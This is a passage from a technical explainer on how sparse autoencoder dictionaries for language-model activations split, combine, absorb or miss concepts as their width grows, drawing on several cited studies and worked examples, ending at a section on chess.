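Their illustration is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the blue and square directions are at right angles and each has length 1, the two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while the combined latent has a strength of √2, about 1.41. The combined latent therefore gives the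 same reconstruction with a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

This is true even if colour and shape are independent, so a "blue square" latent is not evidence that the model treats blue squares as special. Combinations also use up width quickly, since ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. A researcher who searches the nine-latent dictionary for "blue" finds three latents, each missing the blue objects of the other two shapes.

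Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training SAEs, which they call *meta-SAEs*, on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained their main one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The direction of the latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

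The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns leave out much of what distinguishes the latents. Leask and colleagues also tested whether a latent can be identified from its breakdown. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

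This test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, probably about unrelated subjects. The meta-latents' descriptions may also have leaked some of the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote each one from the descriptions of the latents that the meta-latent was active on, and the procedure as described doesn't exclude the latent being tested.

Leask and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE, then retrained the encoder. The meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse, so directions in the wide dictionary can be approximated by sums of directions from a narrow one.

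They conclude from the stitching results that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and from the meta-SAEs that the latents of wide ones can often be broken into simpler parts. If both are true at every width, no width gives a complete list of basic features. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because the experiments cover two small language models and no SAE with more than 98,304 latents.

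### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues defend a version of the conjecture that a wide enough SAE would find the true list of features. They argue that atomic features exist, and that splitting and combination occur when an SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once, to represent each atomic feature separately.

One of their theorems concerns dictionaries that reproduce every activation exactly. Suppose the true dictionary has M features, with at most K present on any input. Under the theorem's conditions, no other exact dictionary can have a lower maximum number of active latents, and any with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

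In the blue-square example, the nine-latent dictionary needs only one active latent where the six-latent dictionary needs two. This is consistent with the theorem because the example doesn't meet its conditions. The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, including red with blue, and their strengths to vary freely. A blue-square latent adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so it can reproduce only one ratio of "blue" to "square" and can't exactly reconstruct inputs with other ratios. The disagreement depends partly on whether features in real models vary in strength independently, and on how much reconstruction error is allowed in exchange for sparsity.

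For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues predict three stages. Take a general feature for pets and specific ones for dogs and cats:

- With one latent for the family, the SAE learns a mixture that is mostly "pet" and fires on all pets.
- With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

So a general latent that splits should eventually come back. They found an example in SAEs trained on an embedding model, where they searched for a latent that detects the prefix "a". This is how often the best candidate fired on inputs with four longer prefixes:

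| SAE width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included some of the general "a" direction. A researcher who searched only this SAE might have concluded that the model has no general representation of the prefix. (The gaps in the general latent at this width resemble feature absorption.)

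But these SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active at once. The limit was 32 for the SAE with 2,048 latents and 128 for the one with 131,072. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the same limit as the widest, the dip disappeared. This suggests that the tight limit on active latents caused the splitting, but leaves open whether extra width alone would have brought the general latent back.

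An SAE can contain both general and specific latents. The widest SAE trained on one embedding model's outputs had 114,762 pairs in which one latent's activity was nested within another's. Some of these pairs formed chains, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that these latents point in similar directions because each contains a shared San Francisco component, which the SAEs' sparsity penalty was too strong to separate out. They couldn't test this because they had no versions of those SAEs with a weaker penalty. In their own SAEs, the median cosine similarity between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though the limit on active latents had doubled here too.

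The two sides also interpret similar evidence in opposite ways. Leask and colleagues write wide latents as sums of narrow ones and infer that the wide latents are composite, while Peng and colleagues write narrow latents as sums of wide ones and infer that the narrow latents are composite. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a single latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which have separate latents in an SAE with 131,072. We can't tell from the algebra which reading is right, because when one set of directions can be written as sums of the other, the reverse can also be true.

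Most latents persist across widths, as described earlier, which favours the atomic reading. But the GPT-2 SAEs don't test the theory's main remedy, because their L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. According to the theory, they might have needed more active latents. Peng and colleagues' evidence is also limited, since all of it from real models comes from embeddings of whole texts. They leave the residual stream of a language model to future work.

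### Tiling a feature manifold

Some features may need several dimensions, rather than the single direction of varying strength described so far. A common example is the days of the week, which GPT-2 represents in a circle. A feature whose possible values form a curve or surface is called a *feature manifold*.

An SAE can represent a circle with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. It can also use many more, each covering a short arc, which Michaud and colleagues call *tiling*. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. The days of the week may be an example of tiling. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday latent at width 768 became separate latents for individual days at 49,152.

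The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the gain comes from. Let the circle have radius 1, and let n latents point in evenly spaced directions around it. A point that lies exactly on one of these directions needs a total strength of 1. A point between two of them needs both, and their strengths add up to more than 1. The lowest average total that still reconstructs every point exactly is

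tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The sparsity penalty falls from 1.273 with 4 latents to 1.055 with 8 and 1.006 with 24, even though 4 are already enough for perfect reconstruction.

The savings are small, but they can still exceed the savings from representing a rare concept. Suppose the circle is present on 10% of tokens and λ is 0.1. Going from 4 latents to 8 saves 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.218 = 0.00218, or about 0.00055 per added latent. In the allocation model, a latent for an ordinary feature with frequency p saves 0.9p, so the four extra latents on the circle save more than latents for four concepts that each occur less than once in about 1,600 tokens. Each latent added in going from 8 to 24 saves more, on average, than a latent for a concept that occurs less than once in about 29,000 tokens. A real SAE would gain somewhat less, because its simple encoder can't produce exactly the right strengths.

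#### When tiling takes over

Michaud and colleagues work out what happens if every feature is a manifold of this kind. They assume, as before, that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and also that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. The larger β is, the sooner extra latents on the same manifold stop helping.

In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so the last latent on each feature must save the same amount. That saving is proportional to pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal for all features gives

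nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If β is greater than α, γ is below 1, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets. The number of features found, D(N), then grows more slowly than the width:

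D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. An SAE with ten times as many latents then finds 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many latents finds about 250 times as many. In very wide dictionaries, the most common feature takes up roughly a fifth of all latents.

One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated the allocation with α = 0.5. They made the most common feature a manifold with β far below α, while every other feature needed only one latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

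#### Do real SAEs do this?

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows α or β for a real model. Their best argument against a wider dictionary spending more and more latents on one feature is that real features probably vary in strength across inputs. The circle in the example has a fixed radius, and this variation would turn it into a ring with some thickness. When they trained SAEs on manifolds that varied in this way, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

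Tiling continued for much longer on hollow spheres, where the radius is fixed. Spheres of six to eight dimensions absorbed at least 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. Even then, tiling takes over only if α is larger than β, and the curves for named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested an α close to zero. Michaud and colleagues also consider a very speculative estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, of 0.07 to 0.34. A tenfold wider SAE would still find about 9.6 times as many features at the bottom of that range, so tiling would hardly matter, but only about 6.1 times as many at the top.

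There is also some direct evidence against large-scale tiling in language models. Latents that tile a manifold finely should have near neighbours pointing in almost the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. An SAE on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these could be duplicates rather than a tiling.

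### Reconstruction error across layers

Curved features could also limit how much a wider dictionary helps, even without runaway tiling. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly reconstruction error falls with width at different layers. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

For each layer, they fitted an exponent for how fast the error falls as width grows. Five-sixths of the way through each model, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that OpenAI researchers had reported for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. At an exponent of 0.181, halving the error takes an SAE about 46 times as wide, even assuming the error can fall to zero. The exponent was lower in the middle and last layers.

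Zaher and colleagues then compared these exponents with the shape of the activations at each layer. They estimated the *intrinsic dimension* (the number of directions in which activations vary locally) and the *curvature* (how far the activations depart from a flat surface). Layers with more curvature gained less from extra width. In the larger model, curvature alone explained 87% of the variation in the exponent when predicting each layer from the others. Curvature and dimension also predicted held-out blocks of layers better than any formula based on depth alone.

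In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the researchers also built 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied the two independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature only 9%. Curvature better predicted the error remaining in the widest SAE, which was almost zero on flat manifolds. The proposed reason is that a sum of a few directions always lies in a flat space, so it can match a curved surface closely only over a small region.

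The fits for Gemma are less precise than you might expect from the number of SAEs, because most layers have SAEs at only two widths and the amount of training varied with width. Only six layers had enough widths to estimate an error that no amount of width would remove, and Zaher and colleagues don't claim that such a limit exists in real models. They also measured only reconstruction error, so their results don't show how many concepts each SAE covered. At a highly curved layer, a wider SAE could have thousands more latents for rare concepts than a narrower one, yet almost the same average error.

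## How can the model represent a concept that no latent reports?

A model can represent a concept clearly in its activations even when no latent seems to track it. Sometimes the SAE has no latent for the concept. The concept is then captured by a combination of other latents, mixed into a related latent, or left in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In other cases the dictionary contains a suitable latent, but it doesn't activate on some of the relevant text, or its label doesn't make clear what it responds to. A larger dictionary helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

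### Combinations of latents

Templeton and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can contain a concept that has no latent of its own. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Chicago activates only the first, Albany only the second, and New York City both. The two latents together identify New York City, but someone searching the labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

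Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out when such combinations are possible. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. In a ReLU SAE, a latent fires on every input whose activation lies on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. So a single latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all the concept's examples from all other inputs.

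Several latents can identify a concept that no single latent can, if we require all of them to fire. Suppose a concept's examples form a cluster in the middle of a plane, with other inputs all around. No straight line separates the cluster from the rest, but three lines can enclose it in a triangle. In the same way, three latents can identify the concept even though each of them also fires on many unrelated inputs.

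Requiring several latents to fire together doesn't isolate a concept when other inputs lie between the concept's examples. If a concept applies at −1 and +1 on a line but not at 0, every latent that fires at both −1 and +1 also fires at 0, so adding more latents doesn't help. A rule that required only one of two latents to fire would work, since one could fire above 0.5 and the other below −0.5, but the theorems only cover rules in which every chosen latent must fire. They also concern what an encoder could represent with freely chosen weights, which may differ from what training finds.

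A dictionary with 16,000 latents has about 128 million possible pairs, so in principle pairs could identify thousands of times as many concepts as single latents. This is an upper limit, because many pairs never fire together, and Zhang and colleagues note that two different sets of latents can pick out the same inputs.

Attempts to delete a concept provide some evidence from real dictionaries. In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) start with a classifier that should detect one property, such as a person's profession, but has also learned to rely on another, such as gender. They set the latents most relevant to gender (typically 20) to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at detecting profession. For most types of SAE, this worked less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, and the trend persisted when they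 varied how many latents they removed. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption makes wider dictionaries worse at isolating concepts.

In their other relevant test, they trained classifiers on only the one, two or five latents most relevant to a concept. The accuracies stayed within a narrow range across dictionary widths and showed no clear trend.

So a wider dictionary may give New York City its own latent, but it may also spread a more general concept over more latents.

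### Feature hedging

When a dictionary is too narrow to give each of two related features its own latent, the latent for one tends to include part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and traced it to the squared error in the training loss.

Suppose feature B accompanies feature A a fifth of the time and never occurs without it. Their directions, a and b, have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE has one latent, which fires with strength 1 whenever A is present and adds the direction d to the reconstruction. The average squared error on tokens with A is

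0.8‖a − d‖² + 0.2‖a + b − d‖²

The best d is the average of the activations that it has to match, which is 0.8a + 0.2(a + b) = a + 0.2b. The errors compare as follows:

| Decoder direction | Error when A is alone | Error when B is present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| a + 0.2b | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Mixing in some of B lowers the average error by a fifth, but it makes the reconstruction slightly wrong on every token, because the reconstruction now includes a fifth of B whether or not B is present. The latent fires equally strongly in both cases, so you can't tell from its activity whether B is present.

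In a real SAE, the latent's strength can vary. If the encoder also reads along the mixed direction, the latent fires more strongly when B is present, so including slightly more of B pays off. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the best ratio for a latent that reads and writes along the same direction. On tokens with A, the average of A's squared strength is 1, and the averages of B's squared strength and of the product of the two are both 0.2. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

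[1, 0.2; 0.2, 0.2]

Its largest eigenvalue is 1.047, so the ratio of B to A is (1.047 − 1)/0.2, or about 0.24.

This agrees well with the experiment. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial activations in which A was present on 25% of samples and B accompanied it on 20% of those. The latent's B component was about a quarter the size of its A component in both the encoder and decoder.

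They also varied how the two features were related:

| Relation between the features | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| B occurs only with A | A plus some of B | None |
| B occurs on 20% of samples with A and 10% without | A plus some of B | Can remove the B component |
| B occurs on 10% of samples with A and 20% without | A minus some of B | None |
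| Independent | A only | Not needed |

The sparsity penalty helps keep B out of a latent only in the second row. There, a latent that includes some of B also fires on samples where B occurs alone, which increases the penalty. When B occurs only with A, including it doesn't make the latent fire more often. Even when the features were independent, the SAE's constant offset included 0.2 of B's direction and added it to every reconstruction.

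#### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for 250 million tokens. They added 64 latents to a copy of the SAE and trained both versions on the same additional 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, training should remove that part. So they measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

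They repeated this for SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell considerably as width increased, but it never reached zero.

The high values in narrow SAEs are good evidence for hedging because the toy models predict them. The small values that remain in the widest SAEs are weaker evidence. New latents tend to point in directions along which activations vary, and ordinary differences between two training runs may lie along those directions too, so a baseline of random directions could underestimate the noise.

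For example, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent fired on code that loads a stylesheet into a web page. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. So before the addition, part of the stylesheet feature was contained in a latent that would naturally be labeled "rel attribute".

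Extra latents don't prevent this mixing if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from five features, with two present on average. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary, one latent per feature, and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, and four of the latents each took on part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with theirs.

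An SAE can lower its loss by mixing correlated features into one latent. In a larger example with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. When two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

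### Reconstruction error

If a feature has no latent of its own and no other latent partly captures it, it ends up in the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is 3c + h, where c and h are perpendicular unit vectors for chemistry and hafnium. An SAE with a chemistry latent but no hafnium latent outputs 3c, so the error is h. The reconstruction accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length, but the information about hafnium is entirely in the other 10%. All of that information is still available to the model, because the SAE doesn't change the activation.

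In this example, the error is the activation's component along h multiplied by h, which is a linear function of the activation. If missing features account for much of the error in a real SAE, a linear function of the activation should be able to predict much of that error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and used 150,000 of them to fit a linear function that predicts the SAE's error from the activation. On the rest, the function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They checked that the function was not mostly correcting for latents firing too weakly, a known side effect of some sparsity penalties.

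The fit splits the error into a linear part, which the function predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. Wider SAEs had less total error, and the function explained a smaller share of it. At the two middle layers tested at many widths, these changes roughly cancelled, so the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given L0. Almost all of the reduction in error from extra width was in the linear part.

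Engels and colleagues infer that features without a latent are mostly in the linear part, because that part shrinks as the dictionary learns more features. They tested this by training separate SAEs on the two parts. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its inputs less well, and its latents were harder to interpret.

But missing features don't account for all of the linear error. The total error, extrapolated to very wide dictionaries, levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became. This extrapolation assumes that the trends continue well beyond the observed widths.

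When the researchers added either part of the error to the model's computation, its next-word predictions got worse, roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise that the model ignores. It might contain curved features like those discussed earlier, or mistakes by the SAE's encoder, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it reflects nameable concepts.

A wider dictionary lowers the error overall, but the tokens with the largest errors mostly stay the same. Among SAEs of different widths on the same layer, the size of a narrow SAE's error on a token was a good predictor of a wide SAE's error on that token.

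### Feature absorption

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, that latent can fail to fire on some of the clearest examples. This happens most systematically when one feature implies another. Every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with latents for both properties has two ways to represent it:

| Word | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
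|---|---|---|
| "snow" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |

With absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction, so the autoencoder can reconstruct "short" equally well with one fewer active latent. If 1,000 words in a text start with S and 10 of them are "short", separate latents fire 1,010 times, and absorption reduces this to 1,000. A penalty on total strength also falls, as it did with the combined "blue square" latent.

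The encoder of the general latent has to change for this to work. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An encoder that reads along s gives 1 for both "snow" and "short". An encoder that reads along s − t gives 1 for "snow" but 1 − 1 = 0 for "short", so the latent does not activate on "short". Its decoder direction can remain s. Someone who inspects only the decoder would see the "starts with S" direction and could not tell that the latent fails to activate on some words that start with S.

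This asymmetry distinguishes absorption from hedging, which changes the encoder and decoder in similar ways. Widening the dictionary also has opposite effects on the two. Hedging occurs because one of the features has no latent, whereas absorption needs a latent for each. A "short" latent can replace "starts with S" only if the dictionary is wide enough to have one, so each specific latent that a wider dictionary adds creates another opportunity for absorption.

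The missed cases can look arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on only 95% of words starting with S. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for American cities that does not fire on New York and Detroit, which each have their own latent.

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues adapted a test from *A is for Absorption*, the 2024 paper by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues that introduced the term. The test uses the first letters of words, which are always known. It finds the main latents for each letter, then looks for words on which these latents fail to capture the letter and other latents compensate. The adapted version also counts cases in which the main latents fire too weakly, and cases in which several other latents compensate together.

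Tests of absorption covered seven types of SAE, each at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption worsened with width in six of the seven types. It worsened only slightly in the seventh, Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is designed to preserve general latents. All widths had the same amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if wider SAEs were trained on more. The patterns differed in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling less well.

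Absorption was less severe in SAEs with a higher L0, as you would expect if the pressure for sparsity causes it. The gaps in Peng and colleagues' latent for the prefix "a" also fit this explanation, since they disappeared when more latents were allowed to be active.

First letters are a convenient test but an unusual kind of concept, because every word that starts with S is a potential exception. A concept with fewer common special cases might be less affected.

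### Low sensitivity

People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. If those are all about watermelons, "watermelons" is a reasonable label, but the examples can't reveal how many other texts about watermelons the latent ignores. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on text similar to its own examples. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but their test detects any failure of this kind, whatever the cause. For each latent, it works like this:

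1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest examples, and the other five come from a sample that favours stronger ones.
2. Give the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it to write ten similar ones.
3. Run the new passages through the original model and the SAE.
4. Record the share of them on which the latent fires.

If a watermelon latent fires on seven of the ten new passages, its sensitivity is 0.7. GPT-4.1-mini gets no label for the latent, so a bad label can't lower the score.

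A low score could still occur because GPT-4.1-mini's passages weren't really similar to the latent's examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with real examples and unrelated text. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages to be indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

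The researchers found 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 1,347 fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 (2%) that fired on a fifth or fewer. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent reliably detects its concept.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the average latent in the wider SAEs missed about twice as many of the new passages. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven types, including Matryoshka SAEs.

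These averages exclude many latents. The test needs 15 examples from two million tokens, which rules out rare latents, and it drops latents that stop firing when a passage is cut short. These filters removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. We can therefore learn little from the test about rare concepts, for which people most need a wide dictionary.

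Some latents may also score low even though they respond consistently, because they detect a narrower property that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the raters identified. For example, one of the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found responded to strings that decode to readable text. Other base64 strings would look just like these to most people, so the latent could score low even if it never missed a string that decodes to readable text.

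### Encoder misses

A dictionary can contain a decoder direction for a concept while its encoder fails to activate the corresponding latent. The encoder has to compute every latent's strength in one simple step. A slower method could search separately, for each activation, for the combination of decoder directions that best reproduces it. Researchers call the encoder's shortfall relative to this search the *amortization gap*, because the encoder applies one learned computation to every input instead of running a new search each time.

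Suppose a model represents five features in two dimensions, with directions 72° apart, and only one feature is present at a time, with a strength of up to 1. When a neighbouring feature is present at full strength, measuring along the first feature's direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31. The first feature's latent therefore needs a threshold of 0.31 to avoid false alarms, and it misses its own feature below that strength. No other reading direction removes the need for a threshold. But a search over the five decoder directions could identify the feature at any strength, because the activation lies exactly along one of them.

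Zhang and colleagues describe another kind of miss, *rank interference*, which affects TopK SAEs. These SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring latents. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8. If the third is the hafnium latent, it does not fire, even though its score is positive and hafnium is present. It could fire at the same score in another sentence where fewer latents score higher.

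Engels and colleagues tested how much of the SAEs' error comes from the encoder. They kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for good latent strengths separately for each activation. The SAEs then explained more of the variance, so the ordinary encoder does lose some accuracy. But the nonlinear part of the error shrank only slightly, so a poor encoder doesn't explain most of it.

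Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to stronger algorithms partly because a better search is not necessarily better for interpretability. If the model's later layers can't read a weak signal, a search that recovers it gives a misleading picture of what the model uses.

A wider dictionary should make encoder misses more common if L0 stays the same. More directions share the same space, so they overlap more, and in a TopK SAE more latents compete for the same k places. This is an inference from the geometry, and the gradient pursuit result doesn't test it.

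### Wrong or vague labels

Sometimes the latent exists and fires correctly, but its label doesn't mention the concept. This matters most when someone searches a website of labelled latents by keyword. A hafnium latent labelled "technical terms in chemistry" won't appear in a search for "hafnium".

Tian and colleagues came across this problem while designing their sensitivity test. In early experiments, they gave the language model an automatic description of the latent along with the example passages. This made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. After inspecting samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

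The standard way of scoring labels is poorly suited to catching vague ones. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model receives a label and a mix of passages, some random and some that activate the latent, and predicts which ones activate it. Given the label "technical terms in chemistry", the model would correctly accept the passages about hafnium and reject most of the random ones, because few random passages are about chemistry, so the vague label would get a high score. A harder test would include passages about other metals.

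A label can also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a latent that fires on both tigers and cars. If the examples that activate it most strongly are all cars, the label will probably be "cars", and a search for "tiger" will miss it. They describe finding latents for a concept and finding concepts for a latent as different tasks that can give different answers.

Researchers can avoid relying on labels by starting from examples of the concept. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for SDXL, a model that generates images. For a concept such as "horse", it generates pictures of horses and uses a second model to mark which parts of each picture show the horse. It then ranks latents by how much larger their share of the total activity is in those regions than in regions showing other objects. Finally, it searches for the smallest set of latents, up to 64, that gives a simple classifier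 95% of the accuracy it would have with every latent. The procedure can therefore find a latent that has a bad label, as well as a concept that several latents share. But it needs examples and a reliable way to mark them, which is easier for horses than for a concept like sarcasm.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of dictionaries with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, wider dictionaries generally had better label scores, perhaps because more specific latents are easier to describe. But the scores don't penalize vague labels much, so they don't show that keyword searches work better in wider dictionaries.

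This is how extra width affects each way of missing a concept:

| Where the concept is, or why the latent misses it | Effect of a wider dictionary | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of latents | Helps specific concepts; can scatter general ones | Theory and concept-removal tests |
| Feature hedging | Helps | Measured from 128 to 65,536 latents |
| Reconstruction error, linear part | Helps | Measured in published SAEs |
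| Reconstruction error, nonlinear part | Little effect at a fixed L0 | Measured at two middle layers |
| Feature absorption | Hurts | Measured from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
| Low sensitivity | Hurts | Measured from about 65,000 to 1 million latents, with rare latents excluded |
| Encoder misses | Probably hurts | Inferred from geometry |
| Wrong or vague label | Unclear | Label scores improve, but barely penalize vagueness |

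## How often do dictionaries miss concepts that the model is known to have?

To measure how often dictionaries miss concepts, you need a list of concepts that the model represents, with evidence for each that doesn't come from the dictionary. The dictionary's *recall* is the share of these concepts for which a search finds a latent. Recall was about 60% for the London boroughs, but the only evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represented them all was that it could name them. A linear probe gives more direct evidence because it reads the concept from the same activations that the SAE reconstructs.

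### Othello

OthelloGPT is a small language model that learns to predict legal next moves from transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players fill a 64-square board with discs and flip each other's discs to their own colour. The transcripts list only the moves, but linear probes can recover the state of each square from the model's activations.

In an early test in 2024, the experimenter trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held an opponent's disc, which makes 192 properties. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 properties, and the other 12 concerned the four central squares.

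The experimenter then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same layer. Only 9 of the 180 properties had a latent that scored above 0.9, a recall of 5%. All nine latents detected whether a square was empty. The best latent for detecting whose disc was on a square scored 0.86, for a corner square. Whether a square is empty and who holds a corner are the easiest properties to detect, because a square is filled once its move appears in the transcript, and a disc in a corner can never be flipped.

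Lack of width doesn't explain this result. The dictionary had more than five times as many latents as there were properties, and almost none of the latents were dead. The properties were also common, since each square is always in exactly one of three states and the average property therefore holds in a third of all positions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency a concept needed to get a latent was about one over the number of alive latents. By that rule, a concept this common should get a latent even in a dictionary hundreds of times narrower.

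A more likely explanation is that the SAE combined squares. One latent fired when five squares in a column, F2 to F6, were all white. As with the blue squares, the sparsity penalty is lower for the combined latent, which needs a strength of only √5, or about 2.24, while five separate latents would need a total of 5. If such runs are common in the games, the SAE can do well without a latent for any single square.

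The figure of 9 also came from an SAE that used the same weights for its encoder and decoder. When the experimenter separated them and tried earlier layers, the count rose to 33, or 18%. The model was poorly trained, with a 5% error rate in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. But a second team trained SAEs of several widths on the original model and reported very similar results at the same layer, so the weak model probably isn't the main cause of the low count.

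Othello may be an unusually hard case for SAEs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes dictionaries trained on another Othello model. Their latents fire far more often than those in dictionaries for language models. In some late parts of the model, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the activation vector. SAEs assume that only a few features are present at a time, and a board with dozens of discs doesn't fit that assumption well.

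Researchers also disagree about whether single squares were the right concepts to look for. A probe shows that information about a square is available, but the model may work with larger patterns, in which case an SAE that finds those patterns is working as intended. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) takes a similar view after comparing SAEs with linear probes on OthelloGPT. It concludes that SAEs give a more robust picture of how features combine, while probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification. Either way, someone searching the dictionary for a particular square won't find it.

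### Chess and the coverage score

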